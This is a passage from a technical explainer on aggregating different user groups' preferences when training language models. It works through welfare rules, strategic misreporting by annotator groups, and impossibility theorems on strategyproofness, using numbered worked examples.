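The prompt included the country, so the model could answer differently for each country. The experiment therefore shows that group weights can spread a model's accuracy more evenly, but not how well they work when groups that disagree must share one answer. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that minimising the worst group's loss may be too conservative and lower average performance. They offer a parameter that balances the two goals, but leave open how to set it. They expect their method to have little advantage over ordinary training when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

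### Allowing for errors in the estimates

Both methods treat their estimates as correct. A policy that maximises estimated welfare will tend to favour responses whose utilities the developer has overestimated, which are often the ones with the least data. Zhong and colleagues guard against this with a pessimistic version of Nash welfare. (A 2026 revision of their paper adds simulations to the 2024 theory.)

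The algorithm first fits all the groups' rewards jointly, as described earlier, and then constructs a confidence set for each group. This set contains every reward function that is plausible given the group's comparisons, and it is wide in directions that the comparisons rarely tested. For each candidate policy, the algorithm calculates the lowest product of the groups' utilities that any rewards in these sets would give. It then selects the policy for which this lowest product is highest.

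Suppose the running example had a fourth response, D, with estimated utilities of 6.5 for group 1 and 5 for group 2. Its product is 32.5, compared with 24 for B. But group 2 has hardly judged any responses like D, so its true utility for D could be anywhere between 2 and 8, whereas its utility for B is between 3.5 and 4.5. If group 1's utilities are known exactly, the lowest plausible products are 13 for D and 21 for B, so the pessimistic rule selects B. D may still be the better response, but only more comparisons from group 2 would show whether it is.

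Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C* · √((r² + d · r² · log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons from each group, M the number of groups, d the number of features and r the number of shared combinations of features that determine the rewards. C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound only if they cover those responses; otherwise C* can make the bound too large to be useful. Zhong and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee an error below a multiple of C* · √(r/n), so the bound can be improved only a little when r is small.

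The same bound holds for the sum, the product and the minimum. This may seem surprising, since the minimum depends on a single group, but all three rules use the same estimates. If no group's utility is wrong by more than ε, then neither the average nor the minimum can be wrong by more than ε. For the geometric mean, the error is at most about ε times

½ · √(U₁U₂) · (1/U₁ + 1/U₂)

This factor is 1.02 at B, but it would be 5 if the utilities were 10 and 0.1. The bound for Nash welfare includes this factor in its constant, which stays moderate only because Zhong and colleagues add C₀ to every reward to keep utilities away from zero. A large C₀ also makes the product behave like the sum. So Nash welfare is as easy to learn as the sum partly because of an assumption that makes the two rules more alike.

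These guarantees cover only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. They compare the algorithm's policy with the best deterministic policy, not with the best lottery over responses. Ruling out lotteries may reduce welfare only slightly when there are many prompts, since a deterministic policy can favour one group on some prompts and the other group on the rest, much as a lottery would. It can reduce welfare a lot when there is a single important prompt. The restriction also fits RLHF poorly, because a policy trained with a KL penalty gives some probability to everything the starting model might write. Zhong and colleagues sketch an extension to such policies, with an extra error term.

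The simulations use 24 groups, three prompts and nine responses, with no language model. The joint method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each group separately. Pooled training stayed far below the best Nash welfare however much data it had, even when every group had equal weight in the pool, so the gap came from discarding the group labels rather than from unequal sample sizes. The policy trained for Nash welfare also beat the pooled policy on both the sum and the minimum of the groups' utilities.

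Training a language model this way would take a lot of compute, because every update of the policy requires a search for the worst plausible rewards. Zhong and colleagues only outline how gradient methods could do the search, and they list large-scale training as future work.

### Changing the rule without retraining

A developer who wants to compare several welfare rules would have to repeat all this training for each one. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, avoid most of that cost by training one policy per reward and then combining the policies. If π₁ and π₂ are the optimal policies for the two groups, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, then the optimal policy for the weighted sum is proportional to

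π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂

This follows because each optimal policy πᵢ is proportional to π₀ · exp(βrᵢ), so the powers of π₀ multiply to π₀ and the rewards add up with the right weights. The system combines the models' probabilities as it writes, so changing the weights requires no retraining, but every model has to run for every reply.

To find the weights, Xiong and Singh define a target set of all utility pairs with welfare of at least c. In each round, they find the point in the target set nearest to the average utilities so far. The direction from the average to that point gives the next weights.

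In the running example, with lotteries, no KL penalty and a target product of 24, equal weights select A first. A gives the groups utilities of 10 and 1, and the nearest target point is about 10.3 and 2.3. Group 2 is much further below its target, so its weight becomes 4.4 times group 1's, and the weighted sum selects C. Averaging A and C gives utilities of 7.25 and 2.75, which lowers the weight ratio to 2.3. The weighted sum then selects B in this and every later round. After seven rounds, the average policy has a product of 23.2, close to B's 24.

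The developer has to choose c. If it is too low, the search stops at a policy that could still be improved. If it is too high, no policy can reach the target, and the method finds the nearest one, which may not have the highest welfare. For maximin, Xiong and Singh prove that a small error in c lowers the minimum only slightly.

The experiments used Llama2-7B with three reward models, for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. These models score qualities of a response rather than the preferences of different user groups, but the mathematics is the same. With ρ = 0.5 and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the method ended at a distance of 0.015 from the target set, compared with 0.103 for combining the policies with fixed weights and 1.314 for training directly on the aggregated reward.

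The evidence that Xiong and Singh's method outperforms MaxMin-RLHF is less clear than they suggest. Its minimum was higher on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but lower on harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146). They also simulated two groups that apply different rules to the same qualities. The projection method came closer to satisfying both groups than a modified MaxMin-RLHF did in seven of ten settings. The modified method's results varied widely, from a distance of 0.12 to 1.34.

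The same set-up could make it practical to serve many groups. If groups agree on how helpful or funny a response is and differ only in how much they care about each quality, the developer needs one policy per quality instead of one per group. Such agreement seems plausible for length or humour, but less so for the reply to the grieving user, because people may disagree about what counts as comforting.

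A developer who can't settle on a rule could also prepare several policies. Shapira and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds a small portfolio of policies so that, for every rule in a wide range, at least one policy is nearly optimal. In the running example, the portfolio might be A, B and C. Decision-makers can then compare the policies' outputs instead of arguing about ρ.

### Rules that need no common scale

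All these methods use numerical utilities, which may not be comparable between people. Alamdari and colleagues propose rules that use only each person's ranking of policies. For each person, they score a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. Multiplying someone's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change this share.

In the running example, we can calculate the shares from areas of the triangle of lotteries. Group 1 prefers B to 27% of all lotteries over A, B and C, while group 2 prefers it to 86%, so by this measure B favours group 2. The max-quantile rule of Alamdari and colleagues maximises the smaller share. It selects a lottery that gives A 21% of the time and B 79%, which both groups prefer to 54% of the others. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however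 many people there are and however much they disagree.

Several other rules can be adapted in the same way. Under the proportional veto core, for example, 40% of the people can together rule out 40% of the policies. This protects minorities without measuring how strong their preferences are.

Ignoring scale has the same drawbacks as rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1. Nearly indifferent groups gain influence, and the result depends on the list of possible responses. The second drawback is serious for a language model because most possible texts are gibberish, and preferring a reply to gibberish means little. A developer would have to measure shares against a sample of sensible replies, and the choice of sample would influence the result.

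Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated task where an inspector can check only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. The researchers gave people's losses different scales at random, then removed those scales when judging the outcome by rescaling each person's result to run from 0 to 1. The geometric mean of the rescaled results was 0.05 under the sum, 0.22 under leximin and 0.54 under max-quantile. But if the larger numbers had reflected larger real losses, it would have been right to give them more weight, as the sum does.

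### Comparing the rules on language models

Few experiments compare the welfare rules while holding everything else fixed, and the closest ones don't use groups of users. *GTAlign* compared four rewards for training a model: the user's welfare alone, the model's alone, a linear combination of the two, and a product form. The product form gave the highest joint welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. Some of that advantage is expected, because *GTAlign* also uses a product to define joint welfare. In most tasks, the product form also did better on tests of whether both sides gained at once, which is more informative because those tests don't depend on the choice of rule.

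*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares standard ways of combining several groups' rewards when the groups don't send their data to a central server. It evaluates them on both fairness and answer quality. It also introduces a rule with a parameter that adapts during training. Adaptation may make training work better, but it makes it harder to identify afterwards which rule the policy follows, which a developer who has promised users maximin should be able to do.

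The group experiments used language models from GPT-2 to Llama2-7B, which are far weaker than those companies deploy in 2026. Stronger models may write better compromises, which would reduce the conflict between groups and make the rules differ less. The algebra linking each rule to its weights would stay the same, and a poorly measured group would be no easier to measure.

### Signs that training is going wrong

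Under maximin, a small group with noisy data can determine how the whole policy is trained. Suppose ten groups are equally well off, and the developer estimates nine of their utilities with a standard error of 0.1 and the tenth with a standard error of 1. The tenth group will appear worst off about 44% of the time, and maximin will then train the policy on the least reliable reward model. The warning sign is that a group's estimated utility keeps rising while new comparisons from its members show no improvement.

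The obvious remedy is to collect more data from that group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a welfare rule to this decision, choosing whose feedback to collect by how much it would improve the quality of the preference data for each type of user. This helps groups that are poorly measured, which may not be the groups the policy serves badly. If more data is unavailable, a developer can merge the group with a similar one or replace the minimum with a moderately negative ρ, so that one bad estimate doesn't receive all the weight.

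When training oscillates, the worst-off group keeps changing and the groups' utilities swing in opposite directions. Smaller steps and averaging usually help. In their experiments, Xiong and Singh average the weights across rounds because they found this more stable than averaging the estimated utilities. Stopping training at an arbitrary point in a swing may produce a policy that favours whichever group came last.

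Utilities near zero cause trouble mainly for Nash welfare. A group with a utility of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, and if the estimate rises to 0.02, the weight drops to 50. Very large and unstable weights are therefore a warning sign. Negative estimates are worse, because the product of utilities then has no sensible meaning. Replacing them with zero removes the training signal for the group that most needs help, because small improvements no longer change its reward. Xiong and Singh suspect that this is why direct training on the aggregated reward did so badly.

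Subtracting the KL penalty from each group's utility before applying the welfare rule, as Xiong and Singh do, can also push utilities towards zero. This placement makes no difference for the minimum, since every group loses the same amount, but it changes the groups' relative weights under the product. For example, subtracting 2 from utilities of 6 and 4 changes the ratio of the weights from 1.5 to 2.

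Finally, the starting model may rarely write what the worst-off group wants. Suppose it gives C only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. With β = 1, the exact maximin policy gives C 3% of the time and B 92%. Raising C to 75% requires β = 10. In practice the result may be worse, because the model learns only from responses it samples during training. In the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, the model was less accurate for two of the five countries before preference training, so their method raised those countries' weights.

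Raising a group's weight can't help if the model never produces the responses that group prefers. The sign of this problem is that the group holds nearly all the weight but its utility stays flat. Before adjusting the welfare rule, the developer should add examples of the missing responses to the training data or prompt the model for them, as Zhang and colleagues did to get more replies with traditional values.

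## How a group gains by misreporting under each rule

Under each welfare rule, the designer takes the groups' reports as true, and a group can sometimes do better by lying. Suppose each group in the running example rates A, B and C from 0 to 10, and the designer treats the ratings as utilities, weights the groups equally and picks one response. In each row of the table, one group lies and the other is honest. The last row uses rankings instead of ratings, with the groups at 60% and 40%, as in pooled training.

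| Rule | Honest result | The lie | New result | Liar's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | Group 2 rates A 0, B 4 and C 10 | C | rises from 1 to 4.5 |
| Product | B | Group 1 rates A 10, B 2 and C 2 | A | rises from 6 to 10 |
| Minimum | C | Group 1 rates A 10, B 0.5 and C 0.5 | A | rises from 4.5 to 10 |
| Borda | A | Group 2 ranks B first, then C, then A | B | rises from 1 to 4 |

### Exaggerated stakes and feigned misery

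Under the sum, only the gaps between a group's ratings matter. Group 1 gains 5.5 when the designer picks A instead of C, and group 2 loses only 3.5, so A wins. If group 2 claims a gap of 10 between A and C, it raises C's sum to 14.5, while A and B total 10 each. C would still win by half a point if group 2 told a smaller lie and rated A 0, B 4 and C 6.

Under the product, the winner depends on the ratios between each group's ratings. Moving from B to A cuts group 2's utility to a quarter, so for A to beat B, group 1 has to claim that A is more than four times as good for it as B, when the true ratio is 1.67. It already gives A the top rating, so it has to lower the others. If it rates B and C at 2, the products are 10 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C, so A wins. Group 2 could manipulate the product too, though it has less to gain. If it rated B at 3 instead of 4, C would win and group 2's utility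 would rise from 4 to 4.5.

Under the minimum rule, group 1 would not benefit from rating A higher, because A's minimum is group 2's utility of 1. Group 1 can instead make A win by rating both B and C below 1.

Under the sum, a group gains by exaggerating how much it has at stake, and under the other two rules by claiming that everything except its favourite would make it miserable. The harm also differs. Group 2's lie under the sum lowers the total from 11 to 9 but makes the worse-off group much better off, which some people would prefer. Under the minimum, a group can gain by posing as the worst-off because maximin gives the worst-off priority. Group 1's lie under this rule leaves group 2 with a utility of 1, the outcome a designer chooses maximin to avoid.

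Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a general test for strategyproofness, which all these rules fail. The test considers every result that one participant could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A rule is strategyproof exactly when reporting honestly always gets the participant their favourite of those results. Under the sum, group 2 can bring about any of the three responses, but reporting honestly gets it A, its least favourite. Under Borda, it can bring about A or B but not C, and reporting honestly again gets it A.

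### Lies about order

If people always choose the response they prefer, only their rankings count under Borda, so a group gains nothing by exaggerating how strongly it prefers a response. It can only change the order in which it ranks the responses.

At 60:40, group 2 can't make C win, because C's score is at most 0.8 and A's is at least 1.2. But group 2 can raise B's score from 1.0 to 1.4 by ranking B first. How much this helps after training depends on β. If the starting model gives each response equally often, the lie raises group 2's utility from 1.2 to 3.9 when β = 10, but only from 2.84 to 2.92 when β = 1. The gain is smaller at β = 1 because training then leaves C with a substantial probability, and the lie removes most of it.

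A group can also keep its favourite first and push the main rival down. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example with three responses and three groups:

- 30% rank X over Y over Z
- 45% rank Y over X over Z
- 25% rank Z over X over Y

With honest rankings, X wins with a Borda score of 1.3, against 1.2 for Y and 0.5 for Z. If the 45% move X to the bottom, X falls to 0.85, Z rises to 0.95, and Y wins with its original 1.2.

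This lie is risky because it helps Z, the option the liars like least. If the groups' shares were 25%, 40% and 35%, X would still win an honest vote, but the same lie would make Z the winner with a score of 1.1.

Maximal lotteries, the rule behind Nash learning, are harder to manipulate in the running example. Group 1 is a majority, so A beats both other responses whatever group 2 reports. But Kim and colleagues find a lie that has a very large effect when there are three groups. Each group has its own favourite among X, Y and Z and is indifferent between the other two. The groups that favour X, Y and Z have shares of 1/3 + ε, 1/3 − ε and 1/3. If every group reports honestly, X narrowly beats Y and Z, so the policy always gives X.

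Now the third group falsely claims to prefer Y to X but compares Z with each of them truthfully. Y then beats X by a wide margin, while X still narrowly beats Z and Z narrowly beats Y. In a cycle like this, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Because Y beats X by a wide margin, Z's probability rises from 0 to 50% when ε = 1/12 and to 94% when ε = 0.01.

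To see how much groups could gain with more realistic preferences than in these constructed cases, Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They grouped people by favourite film and sampled 100,000 comparisons in each run. When one group manipulated, the policy's probability for that group's favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Without a KL penalty, RLHF picks a single film, so its average probably combines many groups that could achieve nothing with a few that could change the winner and gain much more than 6.1 points.

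### What a lie looks like in comparison data

Annotators usually choose between two replies instead of rating them, but a group can exaggerate through its choices too. For C to win under the sum, group 2 must appear to have a gap of more than 5.5 between C and A, and more than 1.5 between C and B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its members would have to choose C over A more than 99.6% of the time and C over B more than 82% of the time. Honest members would do so 97% and 62% of the time. The liars therefore only have to choose their favourite more consistently than honest members would, without ever claiming to prefer something they dislike.

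Kleine Buening and colleagues don't count it as misreporting when an annotator reviews and corrects an honest but noisy answer, because they want to separate strategic lying from correcting mistakes. A designer who sees only the choices can't separate the two so easily, because a group that answers with unusual care may look like one that exaggerates.

Comparisons don't reveal utility levels, so whether a group can pretend to be worse off than it is depends on how the designer sets those levels. If the designer fixes each group's favourite at 10, Group 1 can lower its estimated utilities for B and C by choosing A over both almost every time. To tell the lie shown in the table for the product rule, it would have to choose A 99.97% of the time. Honest members already choose A over B 98.2% of the time and A over C 99.6% of the time, so a designer would need a lot of data to notice the difference.

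### Lotteries and KL penalties

If the policy can be a lottery, the same lies gain less under the product and minimum rules. When group 1 rates B and C at 2, the lottery with the highest reported product gives A 52% of the time and C otherwise. Group 1's true utility is then 7.35, compared with 6 if it reports honestly and 10 if it lies and the designer must pick one response. Under the minimum, rating B and C at 0.5 leads to a lottery of 31% A and 69% C, which gives group 1 a utility of 6.19 instead of 4.5. Under the sum, the lie works as well as before, since the best lottery still gives C every time.

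However, group 1 can adapt its lies. Under the product rule, it can rate A 10, B 1.5 and C 0. The designer will then mix A with B instead of with C, and group 1's utility will be about 8.3.

Under maximin, group 1 can recover the whole gain by rating A at 1 and the other two at 0. Its reported utility from any lottery is then the probability of A, which is never higher than group 2's utility. Maximin therefore chooses A with certainty, and group 1 gets 10.

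The more obvious lie about the minimum gains 1.69 and the better one gains 5.5, so a measure of manipulability depends on which lies the search finds. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* defines regret as the most a participant could gain by misreporting, given what the others report, and warns that a weak search for lies can underestimate it.

A KL penalty smooths the policy further, but it also makes small lies worthwhile, because even a slight change in a rating shifts the probabilities. Without the penalty, a lie too small to change the winner has no effect. Suppose the designer trains on the sum with β = 1 and a starting model that gives each response equally often. If group 2 lowers its rating for A from 1 to 0, A's probability falls from 67% to 42%, and group 2's utility rises from 2.05 to 2.81.

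### When both groups exaggerate

If both groups misreport by rating their favourite 10 and everything else 0, B gets 0 from both, and A and C tie under the sum. Under the product and the minimum, all three responses score 0. An even lottery between A and C scores higher, so a designer who allows lotteries would choose it, giving the groups 7.25 and 2.75.

This result wastes some utility. A lottery with 31% A and 69% B would also give group 1 a utility of 7.25 and would raise group 2's to about 3.06. The designer can't find this lottery because both groups rated the compromise, B, no higher than gibberish, although both truly rank it second.

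The next table shows why the groups might end up there under the product. It gives the true utilities of groups 1 and 2 when the designer allows lotteries and each group can be honest or extreme.

| | Group 2 is honest | Group 2 is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is honest | 6 and 4 | 5 and 4.18 |
| Group 1 is extreme | 8.04 and 2.25 | 7.25 and 2.75 |

Each group does better by reporting extreme ratings, whatever the other group does. Group 2 would be better off if both were honest, but it would get only 2.25 if it alone were honest. Group 1 has no reason to agree that both should report honestly, since it does better when both exaggerate.

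### Proofs about two published methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the pessimistic algorithm of Zhong and colleagues, applied to the sum of utilities, is strategyproof. Both proofs assume unlimited data. The confidence sets in the pessimistic algorithm then shrink to single points, so it maximises the sum of the reported utilities.

There are two responses, a = (1/2, 1/2) and b = (3/4, 0), each with two features. An annotator's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features.

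In an example for the pessimistic algorithm, annotator 1 has weights (1, 0) and annotator 2 has weights (0, 1). Response a is worth 1/2 to each of them, while b is worth 3/4 to annotator 1 and 0 to annotator 2. The utilities sum to 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the algorithm picks a if both annotators report honestly. If annotator 1 instead reports (1, −1), claiming to dislike a feature they don't care about, their reported utility for a drops to 0. The reported sums are then 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the algorithm picks b, and annotator 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

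For MaxMin-RLHF, annotator 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2) instead. Response a is again worth 1/2 to each annotator, while b is worth 3/4 to annotator 1 and 3/8 to annotator 2. The minimum is 1/2 for a and 3/8 for b, so honest reports select a. If annotator 1 tells the same lie, a has a reported minimum of 0 and b wins with 3/8. Annotator 1 again gains 1/4. If the policy could be a lottery, the lie would gain about 0.14. The same false report works in both proofs because it exaggerates the gap between the responses and also makes a appear worthless to annotator 1.

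Another of their proofs concerns how much damage a single annotator can do. Each response now has three features, and the third matters to nobody. The construction works for any number of annotators, but a case with eleven is easy to follow. Ten of them care only about the first feature, with a weight of 1. The eleventh cares only about the second feature, also with a weight of 1. The algorithm accepts weight vectors with a length of up to 10. The responses are approximately

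a = (0.9999, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0.01, 0.99995)

Response a is worth about 1 to each of the ten annotators and nothing to the eleventh, for a total of 9.999. Response b is worth 0.01 to the eleventh and nothing to anyone else. If everyone reports honestly, a wins. If the eleventh annotator instead claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 10, b's reported total becomes 9.9995 and b narrowly wins. The eleventh annotator then gains 0.01, while the other ten each lose about 1.

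The true welfare of the winning response approaches zero as the second feature of b gets smaller. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude from this that one strategic annotator can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare.

The example depends heavily on the limit. The liar claims a weight of 10, while each honest annotator has a weight of 1, so one exaggerated report can match ten honest ones. If the honest annotators also had weights of 10, the total for a would be about 100 and the lie would fail. The proof is therefore mainly a warning about scales that allow weights far larger than those of ordinary preferences. The lie also concerns an irrelevant feature, which is worrying in practice because a designer who checks for exaggeration about known disputes, such as religion, might not check whether someone has falsely reported a strong preference for bullet points.

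### Manipulating the list of groups

Even if every rating is honest, a group can gain by changing the number of groups. When groups count equally, splitting group 2 into two groups with the same preferences changes the sum rule's choice from A to B. Splitting it into four changes the choice to C, which then totals 22.5, against 22 for B and 14 for A.

Group 1 can manipulate the product rule in the same way. If it appears on the list three times, A has a product of 10 × 10 × 10 × 1 = 1,000, B has 864 and C about 410, so A wins. Two copies are not enough, because B still leads by 144 to 100. If the designer allows lotteries, three copies produce a policy that chooses A with probability 62.5% and B with probability 37.5%, which gives group 1 a utility of 8.5.

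Copying a group, the simplest form of padding, never changes the minimum because the copy has the same utilities as the original. Adding a group with different ratings can change it, even if the new group is very small, because maximin ignores group size. Suppose some supporters of A register as a third group and rate A 5, B 0.5 and C 0.5. The lowest rating is now 1 for A and 0.5 for each of the others, so maximin selects A.

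If each person counts equally, splitting a group has no effect under the sum or the product, but overstating its size can change the result. In the running example, group 2 has 40 of the 100 users. It would have to claim more than 80 members to move the sum's result from A to B, and more than 180 to move it to C. Pooled training has no list of groups, but its result depends on how many people from each group give feedback. If everyone always chooses their favourite, group 2 gets C once it provides more than half the comparisons. With 60 annotators in group 1 and 40 in group 2, that would take 21 extra accounts.

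Misreporting is still a problem if the designer finds the groups by clustering answers instead of using a register. A modest number of annotators who answer alike, and unlike everyone else, may form their own cluster. Under maximin, that cluster could determine the whole policy. The number of annotators needed depends on how many clusters the designer allows and how varied the honest answers are.

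### What a manipulator needs to know

These lies may depend on information that groups won't have. Group 1 chose its ratings knowing that group 2 valued A at 1 and B at 4. Real annotators don't see each other's answers, and they judge only a few of the responses a model might give.

The objection has some force under Borda. Suppose group 1 can rank the responses honestly or move B to the bottom, and group 2 can rank them honestly or put B first. At 60:40, the winners are:

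| | Group 2 is honest | Group 2 puts B first |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is honest | A | B |
| Group 1 puts B last | C | A |

If group 2 lies, group 1 does best by putting B last, which gets it A instead of B. But if group 2 is honest, the same lie gets group 1 its worst response, C. Group 2 has a similar problem, since putting B first helps it only if group 1 is honest. Neither group has a lie that is always safe, and a group that guesses wrong about the other may do worse than if it had been honest.

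Under the sum with a KL penalty, a group needs no such information. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a group can gain by lying whatever the others report, as long as it isn't indifferent between all responses and its lowest rating is above zero. It can lower its rating for the response it likes least. If its ratings must add up to a fixed total, it also raises its rating for its favourite by the same amount.

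The reason is easiest to see when the group changes only one rating. Each response's probability is proportional to π₀ · exp(β × total rating). If the group lowers its rating of the response it likes least by δ, that response's weight is multiplied by exp(−βδ) and the other weights stay the same. Some probability therefore moves from that response to the others, in proportion to what they already had. The group likes the others at least as much, and some of them more, so its average utility rises. Other groups' reports affect the size of the gain but not whether there is one. Sun and colleagues prove the result for a broad family of penalties that includes KL.

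Once a group rates its worst response at zero, some information helps it decide how to rate the ones in the middle. Sun and colleagues derive a formula for how the group's utility responds to a small change in each rating. With a KL penalty, the formula reduces to comparing the response's value to the group with the group's average utility from the current policy. The group should overrate responses better than this average and underrate worse ones. In the running example with β = 1, honest ratings give group 2 an average of 2.05, so it should overrate both B and C. To work this out, it needs only a rough idea of how well the model serves it, not group 1's reports. Its members could get that idea by using a model trained on similar feedback.

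Feigning misery also requires fairly little knowledge of other groups' ratings. Under the minimum rule with a single response, group 1 can rate everything except A at 0, and it will get A unless another group also rates A at 0. It doesn't need to know that group 2's rating is 1. If the other group does the same for C, all the responses tie at 0, and the result depends on how the designer breaks ties or whether lotteries are allowed.

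Sun and colleagues also tested two lies with Llama-2 7B, one that requires no knowledge of the other group and one that requires some. One pair of simulated groups cared about harmlessness and humour in an assistant's replies, and another pair cared about the quality and faithfulness of summaries. The ratio of group sizes was 3:7, 5:5 or 7:3. To reduce training, the researchers trained one model for each reward, blended the two models in various proportions, and selected the blend with the highest regularised sum.

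In one lie, which needed no information, a group overstated its size. In the other, it reported β times its own reward minus (β − 1) times the other group's, where β is above 1 and is unrelated to the KL penalty. If the groups are equal in size and β = 2, the other group's reward cancels out of the sum, and the designer unknowingly trains for the lying group alone. When the lying group paid nothing for its influence, both lies raised its valuation of the selected model.

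The experiment shows, on a real language model, that a group can gain from a very simple lie without knowing anything about the others. It used reward models in place of people and a small set of candidate policies, so it doesn't show how often real groups would try this or how well they would do. The proof and the experiment both concern the sum, and a group facing Borda or a maximal lottery would have to know more about the others.

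## What truthful reporting costs, with and without payments

Under every rule in the running example, someone can gain by lying, and a cleverer formula would not have prevented this. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that always pick a single option. If at least three options can win, people may rank them in any order, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one participant always gets their favourite among those options, whatever the others report.

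The reasoning is easiest to follow with two groups. If a rule is strategyproof and every option can win under it, it never picks an option when both groups prefer the same alternative to that option. Suppose group 1 ranks A first, B second and C third, while group 2 ranks B first, A second and C third. Both prefer A to C, so the rule picks A or B. Say it picks A.

Suppose group 2 instead reports B over C over A. B can't win, since group 2 would then have gained by telling this lie in the earlier case. C can't win either, because both groups rank B above it. So A wins, although group 2 puts it last. If any other report from group 2 could change the winner, a group that truly ranked A last would make that report, and the rule wouldn't be strategyproof. So group 2 has no influence while group 1 reports its usual ranking. If the rule had picked B at the start, the same steps would have left group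 1 without influence. The full proof extends this to all rankings and shows that the same group always determines the winner.

The argument needs a third option, because group 2 has to move A below C. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers ratings and any other form of report, so collecting richer feedback doesn't avoid the problem.

Dai and Fleisig considered strategyproofness less pressing in RLHF partly because a reward model scores every response instead of picking a winner. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) weakens that argument. It gives a computer-aided proof that no rule for producing a full ranking can be strategyproof if it treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences.

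### What lotteries allow

Gibbard extended the theorem to lotteries in papers from 1977 and 1978. Suppose a voter swaps two adjacent options, B and C, in their ranking. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can move probability only between B and C. If it also changed A's chance of winning, a voter who cared enough about A would gain by misreporting the order of B and C.

Gibbard used conditions like this to show that a strategyproof rule based on rankings must be equivalent to picking at random, with fixed probabilities, from a set of simple rules. Each of these either depends on a single voter's report (a unilateral rule) or can only choose between two fixed options (a duple).

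The best-known rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and gives them their favourite. In the running example, it chooses A 60% of the time and C 40%, giving group 1 a utility of 7.8 and group 2 a utility of 2.4. Nobody can gain by lying, since a person's report matters only when they are drawn. But B never wins because it is nobody's favourite, and excluding it wastes some utility. A lottery with 45% A and 55% B would keep group 1's utility at 7.8 and raise group 2's to 2.65.

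Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give every person the same expected utility as a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each possible dictator. Their proof assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the model chooses between pairs of responses. Each person's chance of being drawn as dictator must also be fixed before anyone submits a report.

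A similar result holds in pooled training. Suppose the model drafts two of the three replies at random and picks between them with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. If annotators always choose their favourite, users see A 40% of the time, B 33% and C 27%, just as if a randomly drawn annotator had made each choice. If group 2 lies by ranking B first, its utility falls from 2.93 to 2.87. The same lie raised its utility from 1.2 to 3.9 when the developer trained the policy with β = 10. Whether the lie helps group 2 therefore depends on how training turns scores into answers, not on the reward model alone.

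Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship can still achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible sum of utilities. This happens when a small group has a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way, because the draw usually selects someone from the majority. They did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies, where the method lost only a limited share of the highest possible sum. Even so, some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data would have been better off with a model that chose between replies at random.

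### Turning a training problem into an election

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to calculate how much requiring strategyproofness can reduce welfare. They turn an election with m candidates into a training problem with one prompt and m possible responses, one for each candidate. Each response has its own feature, so annotators can value the responses in any way.

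An annotator values their first choice at 1, their second at 1 − δ for a tiny δ, and any lower choice, in place j, at δ(m − j), which is close to zero. The training method produces a policy from these preferences, and the policy's response wins the election. If the training method is strategyproof, this voting rule must be too. The theorem then implies that the voting rule is either a dictatorship or one under which only two candidates can ever win.

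Suppose there are ten annotators, four responses and δ = 0.01. Annotator 1 ranks P over Q over R over S, and the other nine rank Q over R over S over P.

| Response | Utility for annotator 1 | Utility for each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0.99 | 1 | 9.99 |
| R | 0.01 | 0.99 | 8.92 |
| S | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If annotator 1 is the dictator, P wins with a total of 1, although Q would give 9.99. The dictator would lose almost nothing if Q won, but a strategyproof rule can't take that into account. As δ shrinks, the ratio of P's total to Q's approaches 1/10, or 1/k for k annotators. A rule limited to two responses can do even worse. If all ten annotators rank those two at the bottom, the rule's total is at most 0.1, when 10 was possible.

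So with k annotators, no strategyproof method that gives a single response can guarantee more than 1/k of the best attainable welfare. More data doesn't help, because the bound holds even when the method knows everyone's reported preferences exactly. The bound falls as more annotators join, reaching 0.1% for 1,000. If each annotator values their favourite response at 1 and no response below 0, a dictatorship guarantees 1/k, so the bound can't be tightened.

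Kleine Buening and colleagues use another example for lotteries. Each of the ten annotators has a private favourite that nobody else values, and all ten rank the same compromise second, worth nearly as much to them. The compromise gives a total value of almost 10, but random dictatorship always picks a private favourite, for a total of about 1. Duples don't help, because there are so many possible compromises that a fixed pair will rarely contain the right one.

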